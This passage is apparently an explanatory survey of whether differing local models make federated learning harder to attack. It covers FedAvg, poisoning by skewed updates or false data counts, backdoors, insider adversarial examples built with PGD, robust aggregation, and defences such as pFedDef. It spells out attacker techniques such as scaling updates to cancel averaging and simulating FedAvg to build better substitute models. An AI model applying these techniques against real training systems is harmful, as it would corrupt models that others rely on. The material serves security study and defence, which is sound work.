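# Do different local models make federated learning harder to attack?

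## Federated learning, the ways local models can differ, and the attacks in question

Federated learning trains machine-learning models on data that stay with their owners. Each participant, or client, trains on its own data and sends the output to a central server, usually as the parameters of its model (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The server combines what the clients send and returns the result, and the cycle repeats, often for a hundred rounds or more. Researchers at Google proposed the method for phones, which hold photos and typed text that people would rather not upload. Hospitals and banks have a similar problem with sharing their records.

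In the original design of federated learning, every client trains the same network. Some later systems allow model heterogeneity, meaning that each client's local model, the one it trains on its own data, may have its own architecture, size or parameters. The main reason is practical, since a cheap sensor cannot train as large a model as a server can. Sometimes people also argue that heterogeneity improves security, because an attack that works on one model should be less likely to work on different ones. Whether that holds depends on the attack and on what the clients exchange.

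### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced along with the term "federated learning". At the start of a round the server holds the current parameters $w_t$ and picks a random fraction of the clients. Each of these clients copies $w_t$ and makes one or more passes over its own data in small batches, and after each batch it nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the error. Client $k$ ends up with parameters $w_{t+1}^k$ and sends them back. The server then takes an average, weighted by how many training examples each client has:

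$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients in the round, $n_k$ is the number of examples on client $k$, and $n$ is the total over those clients. Each parameter in the new model is the weighted mean of the same parameter in all the returned models.

Averaging only makes sense if parameter number 17 does the same job in every model. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small digit-recognition networks, each trained on a separate sample of 600 images. When the networks started from different random parameters, their average was a bad model. When they started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg therefore restarts every client from the shared $w_t$ in each round. The formula cannot average networks of different shapes, so systems that mix architectures must exchange something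 else.

A single client can also control the average. Take three clients with equal amounts of data and a model with one parameter. Two honest clients send 1.0 and 1.2. The third wants the new value to be 5, so it sends 12.8, and (1.0 + 1.2 + 12.8) / 3 = 5. For any other target $u$, it would send $3u - 2.2$. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that, whatever fixed non-zero weights the server uses, one client that knows the other messages can make the weighted sum equal any vector. The client can do the subtraction separately for each parameter, so a network with a million parameters is no safer than a model with one.

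An attacker can succeed with less knowledge than the proof assumes. If the third client guesses that the other two will each send 1.0, it sends 13 and the average comes out at 5.07, because averaging also divides the error in its guess by three. Real attacks exploit the same tolerance for error. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys and benchmarks attacks including model replacement, in which the malicious client multiplies its update by a factor that grows with the number of participants, to cancel the division. If the client doesn't know that factor, it estimates it by experiment.

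An attacker can also exploit FedAvg's weights. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) points out that a client can lie about how much data it has, because the server cannot see anyone's data. Suppose the honest clients hold 100 examples each and the attacker claims 9,800. The attacker then carries 98 per cent of the weight and needs to send only about 5.08 to make the weighted average 5, which is much less conspicuous than 12.8.

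### Evasion, untargeted poisoning and backdoors

An evasion attack takes place after training. The attacker takes an input $x$ that a model classifies correctly and looks for a change $\delta$, small enough that a person would hardly notice it, such that the model misclassifies $x + \delta$. The attacker usually does this with the same kind of calculation used in training, but keeps the parameters fixed, computes how each pixel affects the error, and shifts the pixels in the direction that increases it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Defenders report adversarial accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly.

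The attacker controls only the input, but its knowledge of the victim's model can range from complete to almost none. If it has the victim's parameters, it computes $\delta$ directly. Otherwise, it computes $\delta$ on another model and hopes that the example fools the victim too. Transferability is the rate at which this works. In federated learning, an internal attacker can reasonably expect it to work, because it takes part in the training and legitimately receives a model closely related to everyone else's. Under FedAvg, it receives the same model. An external attacker has to build or steal a substitute.

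Poisoning attacks happen during training. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants to produce a bad model or keep training from converging. The attacker controls one or more clients, and through them either the training data or the messages to the server. Zhang and colleagues describe a simple method for each. A client can flip labels so that class $l$ out of $L$ becomes class $L - l - 1$, which labels every handwritten 3 as a 6. Or it can compute an honest update and send it with the sign reversed. Neither method requires any knowledge of the other clients, but more refined attacks do. In inner product manipulation, the attacker sends a negative multiple of the honest clients' combined update, and so has to see or estimate that update. In the Fang attack, the attacker tailors the message to the rule the server uses to combine updates, guessing the rule if necessary.

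A backdoor is a poisoning attack with a narrower aim. The attacker wants the model to behave normally until an input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker has chosen, and then to give the label the attacker wants. A common example is a traffic-sign reader that works well but reads a stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed limit. To plant a backdoor, a malicious client trains the model to minimise its combined error on ordinary examples with correct labels and triggered examples with the chosen label. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish attackers by what they control on their own device: some can only swap the local data, others can also change the settings of local training, and the strongest can replace the whole training procedure. All of them must also be able to get the trigger onto an input when somebody is using the model.

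The measure here is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs to which the model assigns the attacker's label. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal a well-made backdoor, because the backdoor does not change it.

### Robust aggregation

Security researchers call a client Byzantine, a term from distributed computing, if it may send the server anything, whether from malice or malfunction. Even one such client can corrupt any fixed weighted average of the clients' messages. The natural fix is robust aggregation, which combines the messages in a way that limits the effect of a minority of false ones.

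The median is the simplest version. For each parameter, the server sorts the values it has received and keeps the middle one. Given 1.0, 1.2 and 12.8, it keeps 1.2, and it would do the same if the attacker sent 12 million instead of 12.8. As long as honest clients are in the majority, the result stays within the range of the honest values. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) derives error rates for this rule. One term grows with the share of Byzantine clients and shrinks only with more data per client, not with more clients. A result within the honest range can also still move the model in the wrong direction. *Fall of Empires* (2019) has a five-client example in which the honest updates are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two Byzantine clients send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the honest mean.

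Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, keeps one client's entire message and discards the rest. With $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are Byzantine, the server adds up the squared distances from each message to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours and keeps the message with the smallest sum. Suppose five clients send 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 12.8, and $f = 1$. Two neighbours count for each message, so Krum keeps 1.1, which scores 0.02, while 12.8 scores about 265. The rule has to ignore distant messages because, if every distance counted, one attacker could shift the centre of all the messages by sending a very distant one, and an accomplice could submit a message at that centre and have it chosen. The guarantee requires $n > 2f + 2$, so withstanding a single attacker takes at least five clients.

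Both rules compare messages with each other, so the messages must have the same format and the honest ones must be similar. For their proof, Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest messages are independent draws from one distribution and do not vary too widely. Parameters from different architectures do not have the same format, but a server can robustly aggregate shared predictions instead, as the Cronus system does.

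### Four ways for local models to differ

The most permissive arrangement lets each client design its own network. Li and Wang (2019), in *FedMD*, had hospitals and companies in mind that need their own designs and may not want to reveal them. FedMD's clients exchange predictions on a public dataset instead of parameters. Such schemes go by the name of federated distillation, since distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. Every client first trains on the public data and then on its private data. In each round it computes class scores for a batch of public examples (5,000 in the experiments) and sends them to the server, which averages them over the $m$ clients:

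$$\tilde f(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} f_k(x)$$

The clients train their models to match the averaged scores on those same examples, then train on their private data for a few passes. Li and Wang tried this with ten clients and report an average gain of 20 per cent in test accuracy over training without collaboration. FedMD can be used with any classifier, but the ten networks were all convolutional, the standard type for images, and differed in the number and width of their layers.

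Clients with different architectures can also share prototypes. A prototype is the average internal feature vector that a client's network computes for one class: run every training image of a "4" through all but the final decision layers and take the mean of the results. Tan, Long and colleagues (2021), in *FedProto*, define client $i$'s prototype for class $j$ as a plain mean:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_{ij}} \sum_{x \in X_{ij}} h_i(x)$$

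where $X_{ij}$ is the set of that client's training images of the class, $n_{ij}$ is their number, and $h_i$ is the part of its network that computes features. The server averages the prototypes class by class and sends them back, and each client adds a penalty to its training that pulls its own prototypes towards the global ones. The messages are tiny. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, a prototype has 50 numbers and the whole network has 21,500 parameters. The architectures in the experiments hardly differed, however. Tan and colleagues themselves speak of "minor differences": on MNIST the convolutional layers had 18, 20 or 22 channels. A result from such a test tells a reader little about networks that are really unlike each other.

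Submodel training cuts the clients' models from one shared network instead of using independent designs. In *HeteroFL*, Diao, Tarokh and Ding (2020) start with a large network on the server and give each client a slice that suits its device. If a layer's parameters are laid out as a matrix, a weak client gets the upper-left corner, a stronger one gets a larger corner that contains the smaller, and the strongest get the whole matrix. Halving the width of the layers leaves about a quarter of the parameters. The clients send their trained slices back, and the server averages each parameter over the clients that hold it. Every client contributes to the upper-left corner, but only the few with powerful devices train the outer region. The models differ in size, but where they overlap they are copies of the same parameters, so they are much more closely related than FedMD's ten networks. Other methods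 choose the slices differently. FDropout, which Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2025) compare with HeteroFL in *Privacy and Accuracy Implications of Model Complexity and Integration*, draws a random slice for each client in every round.

Finally, clients can use the same architecture and still end up with different models, as in personalised federated learning. In FedPer, for example, each client sends its network's lower layers to the server for averaging and keeps its own final layers. The personal part can be very small. In Tan and colleagues' 20-client experiments, FedPer transmitted 106,000 parameters per round on MNIST, compared with 430,000 for FedAvg. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used a much larger network, and FedPer transmitted 225 million of 235 million parameters, so clients shared about 96 per cent of the model.

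Differences between local models are separate from data heterogeneity, in which clients' data come from different distributions. A children's hospital and a geriatric ward have different patients even if they train identical networks. Ten different networks can also train on random draws from one pool, and Li and Wang ran FedMD that way as well as with skewed data. The two are easy to confuse because they often occur together (clients often want personal parameters because their data are unusual) and because both make honest messages differ. The distinction matters for security because data heterogeneity mostly helps the attacker. *HYDRA-FL* (2024) and *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) both report that malicious clients can hide among honest ones that already differ from one another.

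Tan and colleagues separated the effect of different networks from that of skewed data, but only for accuracy. They ran FedProto on skewed data with identical networks and again with slightly different ones, and average test accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every setting. Testing the security claim requires the same design with an attacker added.

### The claim and its ancestry

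The claim that different local models make federated learning harder to attack seems to have no standard statement. *Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, a survey by Ye, Fang and colleagues (2023), has the closest wording. It lists as one benefit of heterogeneity the use of complementary knowledge, "improving learning performance and robustness under complex and uncertain environments". That sentence covers differences in data, networks and devices as well as in models, and it does not mention attackers. When the survey discusses attacks, it lists the robustness of heterogeneous models among the problems that still need work.

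Other founding papers and surveys claim less. In *A Survey on Model-heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2023) name two advantages: fewer delays from slow devices and better use of fast ones. Diao and colleagues base their case on the amount of computation and communication required, Li and Wang on privacy and intellectual property. Tan and colleagues claim protection against an attacker who wants to reconstruct private data. They credit this to the prototypes, which are averages that they say nobody can undo without access to the local model. Németh and colleagues also studied privacy. They tested whether an attacker can tell that a given record was in a client's training data, and found that choosing slices at random made this harder.

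*Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) starts from the opposite premise, that differences in data, communication and architecture together weaken aggregation and make poisoning harder to detect. This premise, too, groups several kinds of difference together.

The idea that diversity protects against attack is older than federated learning. Stephanie Forrest and colleagues argued in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997) that computers with identical software share the same weaknesses, so one exploit works on all of them. They proposed varying programs at random without changing what the programs do. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and colleagues used the argument to criticize Microsoft's dominance of desktop computing. The analogy suits an attacker who finds a flaw in one machine and tries it on the next, which is roughly how evasion by transfer works. It suits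 poisoning less well because federated clients, unlike computers that just run different operating systems, learn from each other, and the channel that carries useful knowledge between different models can also carry false knowledge.

Machine learning already uses diversity in ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) describes the classic arrangement, in which models with different architectures train on the same dataset and a majority vote decides each prediction. An adversarial example then has to fool most of the models at once. Federated clients with different models do not get this protection automatically, because each client normally relies on its own model alone. Any benefit has to come from the models being hard to attack individually.

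The claim makes three separate predictions, and any of them could hold while the others fail. One, about evasion, is that adversarial examples made on one client's model should transfer less well to another client's model if the two differ. How much less should depend on how they differ. Personal parameters within one architecture are a smaller change than a new architecture, and HeteroFL's overlapping slices may be hardly any change at all.

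FedMD's messages should give a poisoning attacker less influence than FedAvg's. A malicious FedMD client cannot directly set the parameters of another client's network; it can only influence the scores that others imitate on public examples. But the server still takes a plain average, so the three-client arithmetic applies to each score as it did to each parameter. Li and Wang's clients exchange raw scores, which have no upper limit. If they sent probabilities instead, each between 0 and 1, one client in ten could move the average by at most 0.1. Any protection here comes from what the clients exchange, since ten identical networks exchanging probabilities would get the same bound. It would therefore be a mistake to compare FedMD with FedAvg and attribute the difference to diverse architectures.

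The remaining prediction is that keeping parameters local protects them from poisoning, since the server cannot overwrite parameters it never sends. This is clearly true for a client that shares nothing, but that client also gains nothing from the federation. For other clients, it depends on which layers contain the backdoor. If it is in the lower layers, which FedPer averages, a client's private final layers receive features that the attacker has already shaped. Protection then depends on whether training on clean local data makes those final layers ignore these features.

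## Adversarial examples passed between clients with different parameters

In an internal evasion attack, one client in federated learning makes adversarial examples to fool another. Kim, Singh and colleagues (2022) introduce these attacks in *pFedDef* with the example of email users who train spam filters together through personalised federated learning, so that each gets a filter suited to their own mail. A spammer can join the group, receive a filter much like everyone else's, rework a message on their own computer until it gets through that filter, and then send it to the others. Kim, Singh and colleagues measured how well personal parameters protect against such attacks, and presented a revised version of the work at the AISTATS conference in 2023.

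### How an insider makes the example

The attacker begins by behaving well. It trains on its own data and sends honest updates, so the server has nothing to detect. Once training is over, it takes an input $x$ with correct label $y$ and alters it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

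$L$ is the error of the attacker's own model, which has parameters $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the error. The sign function keeps only that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The projection $\Pi$ keeps the total change within $S$, the set of changes small enough to go unnoticed. With pixel values from 0 to 255, steps of 2 and a limit of 8 per pixel, a pixel that starts at 100 might go to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stay there because the projection turns 110 back into 108.

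Finally, the attacker sends the altered input to the victim. The attacker does all the computation on its own device and never needs to query the victim's model.

Under FedAvg, the attacker and victim have the same parameters $\theta$, so any input that fools the attacker's model also fools the victim's. If all clients train alone, the attacker knows only the task and its own model. Personalised federated learning falls between these cases, and how much the attacker knows about the victim's model depends on which parameters the clients keep local.

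### What FedEM keeps private

Kim and colleagues tested a personalisation method called FedEM, which Marfoq, Neglia and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Multi-Task Learning under a Mixture of Distributions*, designed for clients with different data. It assumes that each client's data are a mixture of $M$ underlying distributions, in proportions that vary from client to client. The clients jointly train one network for each distribution, and client $c$ predicts with its own weighted combination of them:

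$$h_c(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_{c,m}\, h_{\theta_m}(x)$$

The weights $\pi_{c,m}$ are positive and add up to 1. To find them, a client measures each network's error on each of its own training examples. Suppose the current weights are equal and the three networks have errors of 0.1, 1 and 2 on some example. FedEM assigns 64 per cent of the example to the first network, 26 per cent to the second and 10 per cent to the third, in proportion to $e^{-0.1}$, $e^{-1}$ and $e^{-2}$. Each network's new weight is its average share over all the client's examples. The client trains each network with the examples weighted by that network's shares. The server then averages each network across clients and sends the averaged networks back.

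Kim and colleagues used $M = 3$, so an insider receives all three of the victim's networks and lacks only the three weights. The third weight follows from the other two, which leaves two unknown numbers in a model with millions of parameters.

Those two numbers can still matter. For example, an attacker might have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and a victim 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If the attacker runs PGD on its own weighted combination of the networks, it mostly learns how to fool the first network, which the victim hardly uses. But the attacker could instead look for a change that fools all three networks at once.

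### Accuracy under attack

For their main test, Kim and colleagues split CIFAR-10 unevenly among 40 clients and trained for 150 rounds. The attacker took ten PGD steps. Every network was a MobileNetV2, a compact design for phones, so the clients had different parameters but the same architecture. The comparison also changes the number of networks per client, since a FedEM client combines three and a FedAvg client has one.

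In the 2023 version, FedAvg had an accuracy of 0.93 on clean inputs and 0.00 under internal attack. Clients that trained alone scored 0.38 on clean inputs and 0.33 under attack, and FedEM clients scored 0.76 and 0.13. FedEM was therefore 17 points less accurate than FedAvg on clean inputs and 13 points more accurate under attack, which makes it a poor choice unless attacks are common. The 2022 version ranks the three the same way under attack (FedAvg 0.00, FedEM 0.10, training alone 0.38), but FedEM was slightly more accurate than FedAvg on clean inputs, at 0.84 against 0.81.

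The table adds results for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, and for MovieLens, a set of film ratings that the model uses to sort users into five groups. The MovieLens figures come from the 2022 version. The last column is adversarial accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, internal attack | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
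| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Local only | 0.38 | 0.33 | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | FedEM | 0.76 | 0.13 | 17% |
| CIFAR-100 | FedAvg | 0.31 | 0.01 | 3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Local only | 0.29 | 0.04 | 14% |
| CIFAR-100 | FedEM | 0.34 | 0.03 | 9% |
| MovieLens | FedAvg | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0% |
| MovieLens | Local only | 0.59 | 0.12 | 20% |
| MovieLens | FedEM | 0.64 | 0.10 | 16% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack lowers the accuracy of local models by only 5 points from 38 per cent, but this is weak evidence that local training protects them, because they are already wrong 62 per cent of the time. The two accuracies also come from different inputs. Kim and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the victim's own test data and adversarial accuracy on altered inputs from the attacker's data. A client that trained mostly on cats and dogs may misclassify another client's unaltered images of trucks.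 Isolating the effect of the perturbation would require the victim's accuracy on the attacker's unaltered inputs. For local models, that accuracy is probably below 38 per cent, which would mean that the perturbation lowered it by less than 5 points.

The attack may have done so little because the victim's model really was different, or because the attacker's model was too poor to build good examples on. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) reports a transfer rate that counts only inputs that both models classify correctly before the attack and that fool the attacker's own model afterwards, so a weak victim model cannot make the rate look low. The rate was 2.49 per cent when the attacker had 1 per cent of the training data, and 57.69 per cent when it had 10 per cent. A client in Kim and colleagues' test holds about 2.5 per cent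 of the data on average, so a poor source model probably explains part of the result. It doesn't explain all of it, because in the 2022 version an attack from a separately trained outside model left local clients at 0.36, hardly lower than the 0.38 under internal attack.

Diversity protected clients less on the other two datasets. Clients that had exchanged nothing still lost about 86 per cent of their accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 80 per cent on MovieLens, and FedEM clients lost slightly more, 91 and 84 per cent. Independently trained models can thus still make the same mistakes. The large gap between local training and FedEM appears only on CIFAR-10.

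### Measuring how alike two models are

To explain their results, Kim and colleagues measured the inter-boundary distance between clients' models. Start from an input that both models classify correctly and move it in a fixed direction until one model changes its answer, then keep going until the other does. The distance is the gap between those two points:

$$I_d(h, h', x) = \left| N_d(h, x) - N_d(h', x) \right|$$

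$N_d(h,x)$ is how far $x$ must move in direction $d$ before model $h$'s prediction changes. If the prediction changes after 2 units for the attacker's model and after 5 for the victim's, the distance between the two models along $d$ is 3, and a perturbation of length 2 in that direction fools only the attacker's model.

In the 2022 version, the average distance between models on CIFAR-10, measured along the directions that adversarial examples take, was 49.7 for local models, 10.0 for FedEM models and zero for FedAvg, where the models are identical. Adversarial accuracy follows the same order. The sizes of the distances are harder to interpret, because the attacker's perturbations could be at most 4.0 long, well below the average of 10.0 between FedEM models, yet about 90 per cent of the altered inputs fooled the victim. Presumably the average conceals many inputs on which the two models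 change their predictions at nearly the same point. The distance is more clearly a poor guide on MovieLens, where it was 10.21 between local models and 0.10 between FedEM models, but adversarial accuracy differed by only two points.

Gradient alignment is a more direct measure. Let $g_A$ and $g_V$ be the gradients of the attacker's and the victim's errors with respect to the input. If the perturbation has length $\epsilon$ and is small enough for the error to change roughly in a straight line, then, as Li and colleagues derive, it raises the victim's error by

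$$\Delta l = \epsilon\, \frac{g_A^{\top} g_V}{\lVert g_A \rVert} = \epsilon\, \lVert g_V \rVert \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. When the models are identical the cosine is 1, and the attacker does as much damage as if it held the victim's model. With a cosine of 0.5 it does half as much and can make up for this by doubling $\epsilon$, if nobody notices. To protect the victim completely, its gradient would have to be at right angles to the attacker's, or point the other way. Two models trained for the same task have little reason to be that different, since both must respond to the same features of the input. This also fits the losses on CIFAR-100 and MovieLens.

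### Adding adversarial training

Since personal parameters protect so little by themselves, Kim and colleagues combined them with adversarial training, in which a model learns from perturbed inputs with correct labels. The aim is to find parameters that keep the error low even for the worst perturbation allowed:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

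Training alternates between the two parts, with PGD finding a $\delta$ that raises the error on each example and an ordinary training step then lowering the error on $x + \delta$. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies this with Danskin's theorem. Under the theorem, if the functions are smooth, the gradient at the worst perturbation is also a gradient of the worst-case error. When clients train this way under FedAvg, the method is called federated adversarial training.

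Kim and colleagues' version, pFedDef, runs on top of FedEM. Every ten rounds, each client runs PGD on its current local model to generate new adversarial examples, which by default make up about 15 per cent of its training set. Phones with little battery may not be able to generate that many, so pFedDef has stronger clients generate more and balances the extra work so that each of the three shared networks is trained on enough adversarial examples. Weaker clients benefit because they use the same networks.

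Against internal attacks on CIFAR-10, pFedDef had an adversarial accuracy of 0.48, 60 per cent higher than the 0.30 of federated adversarial training. Against external attacks, generated with a FedAvg model trained separately from a different random start, federated adversarial training did better, with 0.77 to pFedDef's 0.62. The 2022 version shows the same reversal. In that version, pFedDef had 0.42 against internal attacks and 0.60 against external ones, while federated adversarial training had 0.26 and 0.69. Both methods had an accuracy of 0.74 on clean inputs, so a difference in clean accuracy does not explain the reversal.

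Moving from outside the federation to inside gains the attacker 47 points against federated adversarial training and 14 against pFedDef. On these figures, pFedDef lets fewer attacks through if insiders launch more than about 45 per cent of them. Where anyone can install an app and become a client, a sensible attacker will be an insider, so the internal figure is the relevant one. A consortium of five hospitals that know each other might reasonably choose federated adversarial training.

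On CIFAR-100, pFedDef's disadvantage against outsiders almost disappears. Its accuracy under attack was 0.29, compared with 0.31 for federated adversarial training, and each had a standard deviation across clients of at least 0.05. Against insiders, pFedDef's accuracy was 0.16, more than double the 0.07 for federated adversarial training, but the victim still answered incorrectly in about five in six attacks.

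The comparison between the two defences changes the number of networks as well as the parameters, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from the clients being different. Kim and colleagues came closer to isolating this effect in another experiment. They took models from federated adversarial training, which are identical at the end, and let every client continue training on its own data without sharing the result. As the models drifted apart, adversarial accuracy under internal attack rose steadily, while accuracy on clean inputs rose at first and then fell as the clients began to overfit their small datasets. Architecture, number of networks and earlier exchanges all stayed the same, so the diverging parameters probably caused the gain in adversarial accuracy, though the divergence itself came from training on different data.

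### Attackers who combine models

An attacker can also combine several models. Kim and colleagues simulated up to three colluding clients, each holding one of FedEM's three underlying networks. Each colluder computed a perturbation for the same input, and they averaged the results. Against plain FedEM, the attack succeeded more often with every colluder added. pFedDef was much more resistant, because its adversarial training covers all three networks.

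One attacker can do alone what Kim and colleagues had three attackers do, because FedEM's server sends all three networks to every client. The adversarial accuracy of 0.13 in the table comes from an attacker who used only its own combination of the networks, so it is best read as an upper limit on its robustness to an attacker who knows how FedEM works.

### Scrambled labels

Kim and colleagues also ran one poisoning test, in which 10 of the 40 clients scrambled their training labels to spoil the others' models. Test accuracy fell under both FedAvg and FedEM, so FedEM's personalisation alone did not prevent the damage. The adversarially trained version of each method resisted better, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its experience with abnormal inputs during training.

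Scrambled labels are also among the milder forms of poisoning. Kim and colleagues concede that FedEM and pFedDef are vulnerable to clients that send very large false updates. The usual remedy is robust aggregation, but the standard rules are designed for one model per client, and FedEM's server combines several. Kim and colleagues leave finding a suitable rule to future work.

### An attacker who never sees the shared model

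In the attacks described so far, the insider could read its own model's parameters. Li and colleagues doubt that this is realistic for an app such as Google's keyboard, whose software encrypts and hides the model on the phone. Their attacker controls some clients and behaves honestly during training, but afterwards has only those clients' data. It trains a substitute model from scratch, makes adversarial examples on the substitute and tries them on the shared model. In the basic set-up, 100 clients with equal random shares of CIFAR-10 trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, with ten clients taking part in each round.

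An attacker needs data from only a few clients to train an effective substitute model. When Li and colleagues first trained the substitute on a larger dataset and used image augmentation, data from 7 clients gave a transfer rate of about 80 per cent. These two changes also raised the rate from about 3 per cent to 36 per cent with 1 client's data, and from about 3 per cent to 48 per cent with 2 clients' data.

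Li and colleagues also varied how many clients the server averages in each round, and found that adversarial examples transferred less when it averaged more. For ResNet50, the rank correlation between the number of clients averaged and the transfer rate was −0.79 when the attacker had all the training data and −0.71 when it had 30 clients' data. A smaller network gave similar values. Li and colleagues explain this with a standard decomposition of error. If $n$ models are trained independently and their outputs are averaged, the expected error on an adversarial example is a fixed part plus a part that shrinks as $1/n$. FedAvg only loosely fits this description, because it averages parameters instead of outputs and starts all clients from the same parameters in each round.

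A simpler explanation for at least some of the effect is that the attacker trained its substitute model differently from the target. Examples from a centrally trained model transferred to another centrally trained model at a rate of 91 per cent, but to a federated one at 72 per cent. Between two federated models, the rate was 99.8 per cent. An attacker can exploit this by dividing its data among simulated clients and running FedAvg on its own computer. When Li and colleagues tried this, the rate climbed to 99 per cent as the attacker's share of the data grew, and the attacker did not need to know how the real data were divided.

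All of the clients in this study use one shared model, so model heterogeneity can't explain its results. Skewed data still reduced transfer, with lower rates when each client held fewer classes. The rank correlations for ResNet50 were 0.80 with 10 clients and 0.76 with 100. When the data was skewed in another way, the smaller network showed no clear relationship between skew and transfer. Personalised systems usually have skewed data too, so anyone who compares them with FedAvg on evenly divided data would attribute protection from the skewed data to the personal parameters.

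Hiding the model matters far more than averaging or skew. Li and colleagues repeated the attack with copies of the federated model saved partway through training. The final model had trained for about 75 rounds, but a copy from round 20 gave a transfer rate of 90 per cent. A client that left the federation early could therefore still attack it much later.

### Models that differ by a few passes over the data

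Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) consider such current or former clients in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*. The paper uses FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that adds a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w^t \rVert^2$ to each client's training loss to keep its parameters $w$ close to the shared $w^t$. The attacker's and the victim's models start every round identical and drift apart only during local training.

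Xiong and colleagues prove a limit on how differently two such models can respond to an adversarial example $x'$. If the error changes at a rate of at most $\iota$ as the parameters change, then

$$\left| l(w_A; x') - l(w_V; x') \right| \le \iota\, \lVert w_A - w_V \rVert$$

An example that causes a large error in the attacker's model must then cause a large error in any model with nearly the same parameters. The paper also bounds the distance between the two clients' parameters in terms of how much their class proportions differ. The printed formula sums the signed differences, which always cancel to zero, but the experiments use absolute differences, which is presumably what the formula was meant to use.

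The inequality is useful to the attacker because it shows that models with similar parameters are fooled by the same adversarial examples. It doesn't guarantee that different parameters will protect the defender, since models with very different parameters may also be fooled by the same examples. For instance, shuffling the order of the units inside a network and rearranging the connections to match changes the parameters a great deal but leaves every prediction the same.

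In each experiment, 10 or 100 clients trained the same image network, one of two tested, on CIFAR-10 or on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Attacks succeeded less often as the parameter distance grew, and the gap between the two models' errors tended to widen with the difference in their data (rank correlations above 0.4 and 0.5 on the two datasets). But the models never differed enough to help an undefended victim, whose accuracy fell below 1 per cent under all four attacks, for both networks and both datasets, whether the data were evenly divided or skewed.

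With federated adversarial training, the smaller network's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 recovered to between 78 and 84 per cent when the data was evenly divided, but only to between 45 and 49 per cent when it was skewed. Xiong and colleagues' defence adds a filter that breaks each image into components and learns to weaken the ones that attacks exploit. It gained about 2 points with even data and 5 with skewed data. In Kim and colleagues' study, skew had the opposite effect, and clients using federated adversarial training became easier for insiders to fool as their data became more alike. The two studies use different attacks, and Xiong and colleagues also gave clients with skewed data three local passes per round instead of one, so the data may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

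FedEM's 13 per cent on CIFAR-10 is better than Xiong and colleagues' figures of less than 1 per cent. Lasting differences between FedEM's clients may partly explain the gap, since FedProx keeps pulling its clients back together. But the attacks also differed. Kim and colleagues used ten steps of plain PGD, while Xiong and colleagues used 100 steps and several attack methods. Neither group ran the stronger attacks on FedEM.

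## Whether a different architecture adds protection against adversarial examples

The clients in the experiments above had different parameters but the same architecture. Different architectures should make the models less alike. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to compare. Outside federated learning, researchers have found that adversarial examples usually transfer less well between such designs than between similar models, but still often enough to be useful to an attacker.

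### Why adversarial examples transfer

Two models that learn the same task well from similar data must draw the boundaries between classes in roughly the same places. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how close these boundaries are, using the inter-boundary distance that Kim and colleagues later applied to federated clients. On MNIST, an average perturbation of length 1.64 moved an image to one neural network's boundary, and another network's boundary was only 0.32 further. The attacker could use perturbations of length 5, more than enough to cross both. Boundaries were also close between a neural network, a support vector machine and a logistic regression, which differ from each other much more than two neural networks do.

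An attacker also has many directions in which to perturb an input, and needs only one that fools both models. For two fully connected networks of different depth, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 mutually perpendicular directions that fooled the first network, 25 of which also fooled the second. For two convolutional networks, the numbers were 15 and 2. The architecture therefore affects how many of these directions two models share.

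However, Tramèr and colleagues also built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, although both were vulnerable to direct attack. A different architecture can therefore, in principle, protect a client against transferred examples, at least on specially constructed data.

The gradient-alignment formula that Li and colleagues applied to federated learning comes from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* It applies when the attacker has a limit on the total length of the perturbation. Attacks on images more often limit the change to each pixel. In that case, the attacker moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that its own gradient $g_A$ indicates, and the victim's error rises by approximately

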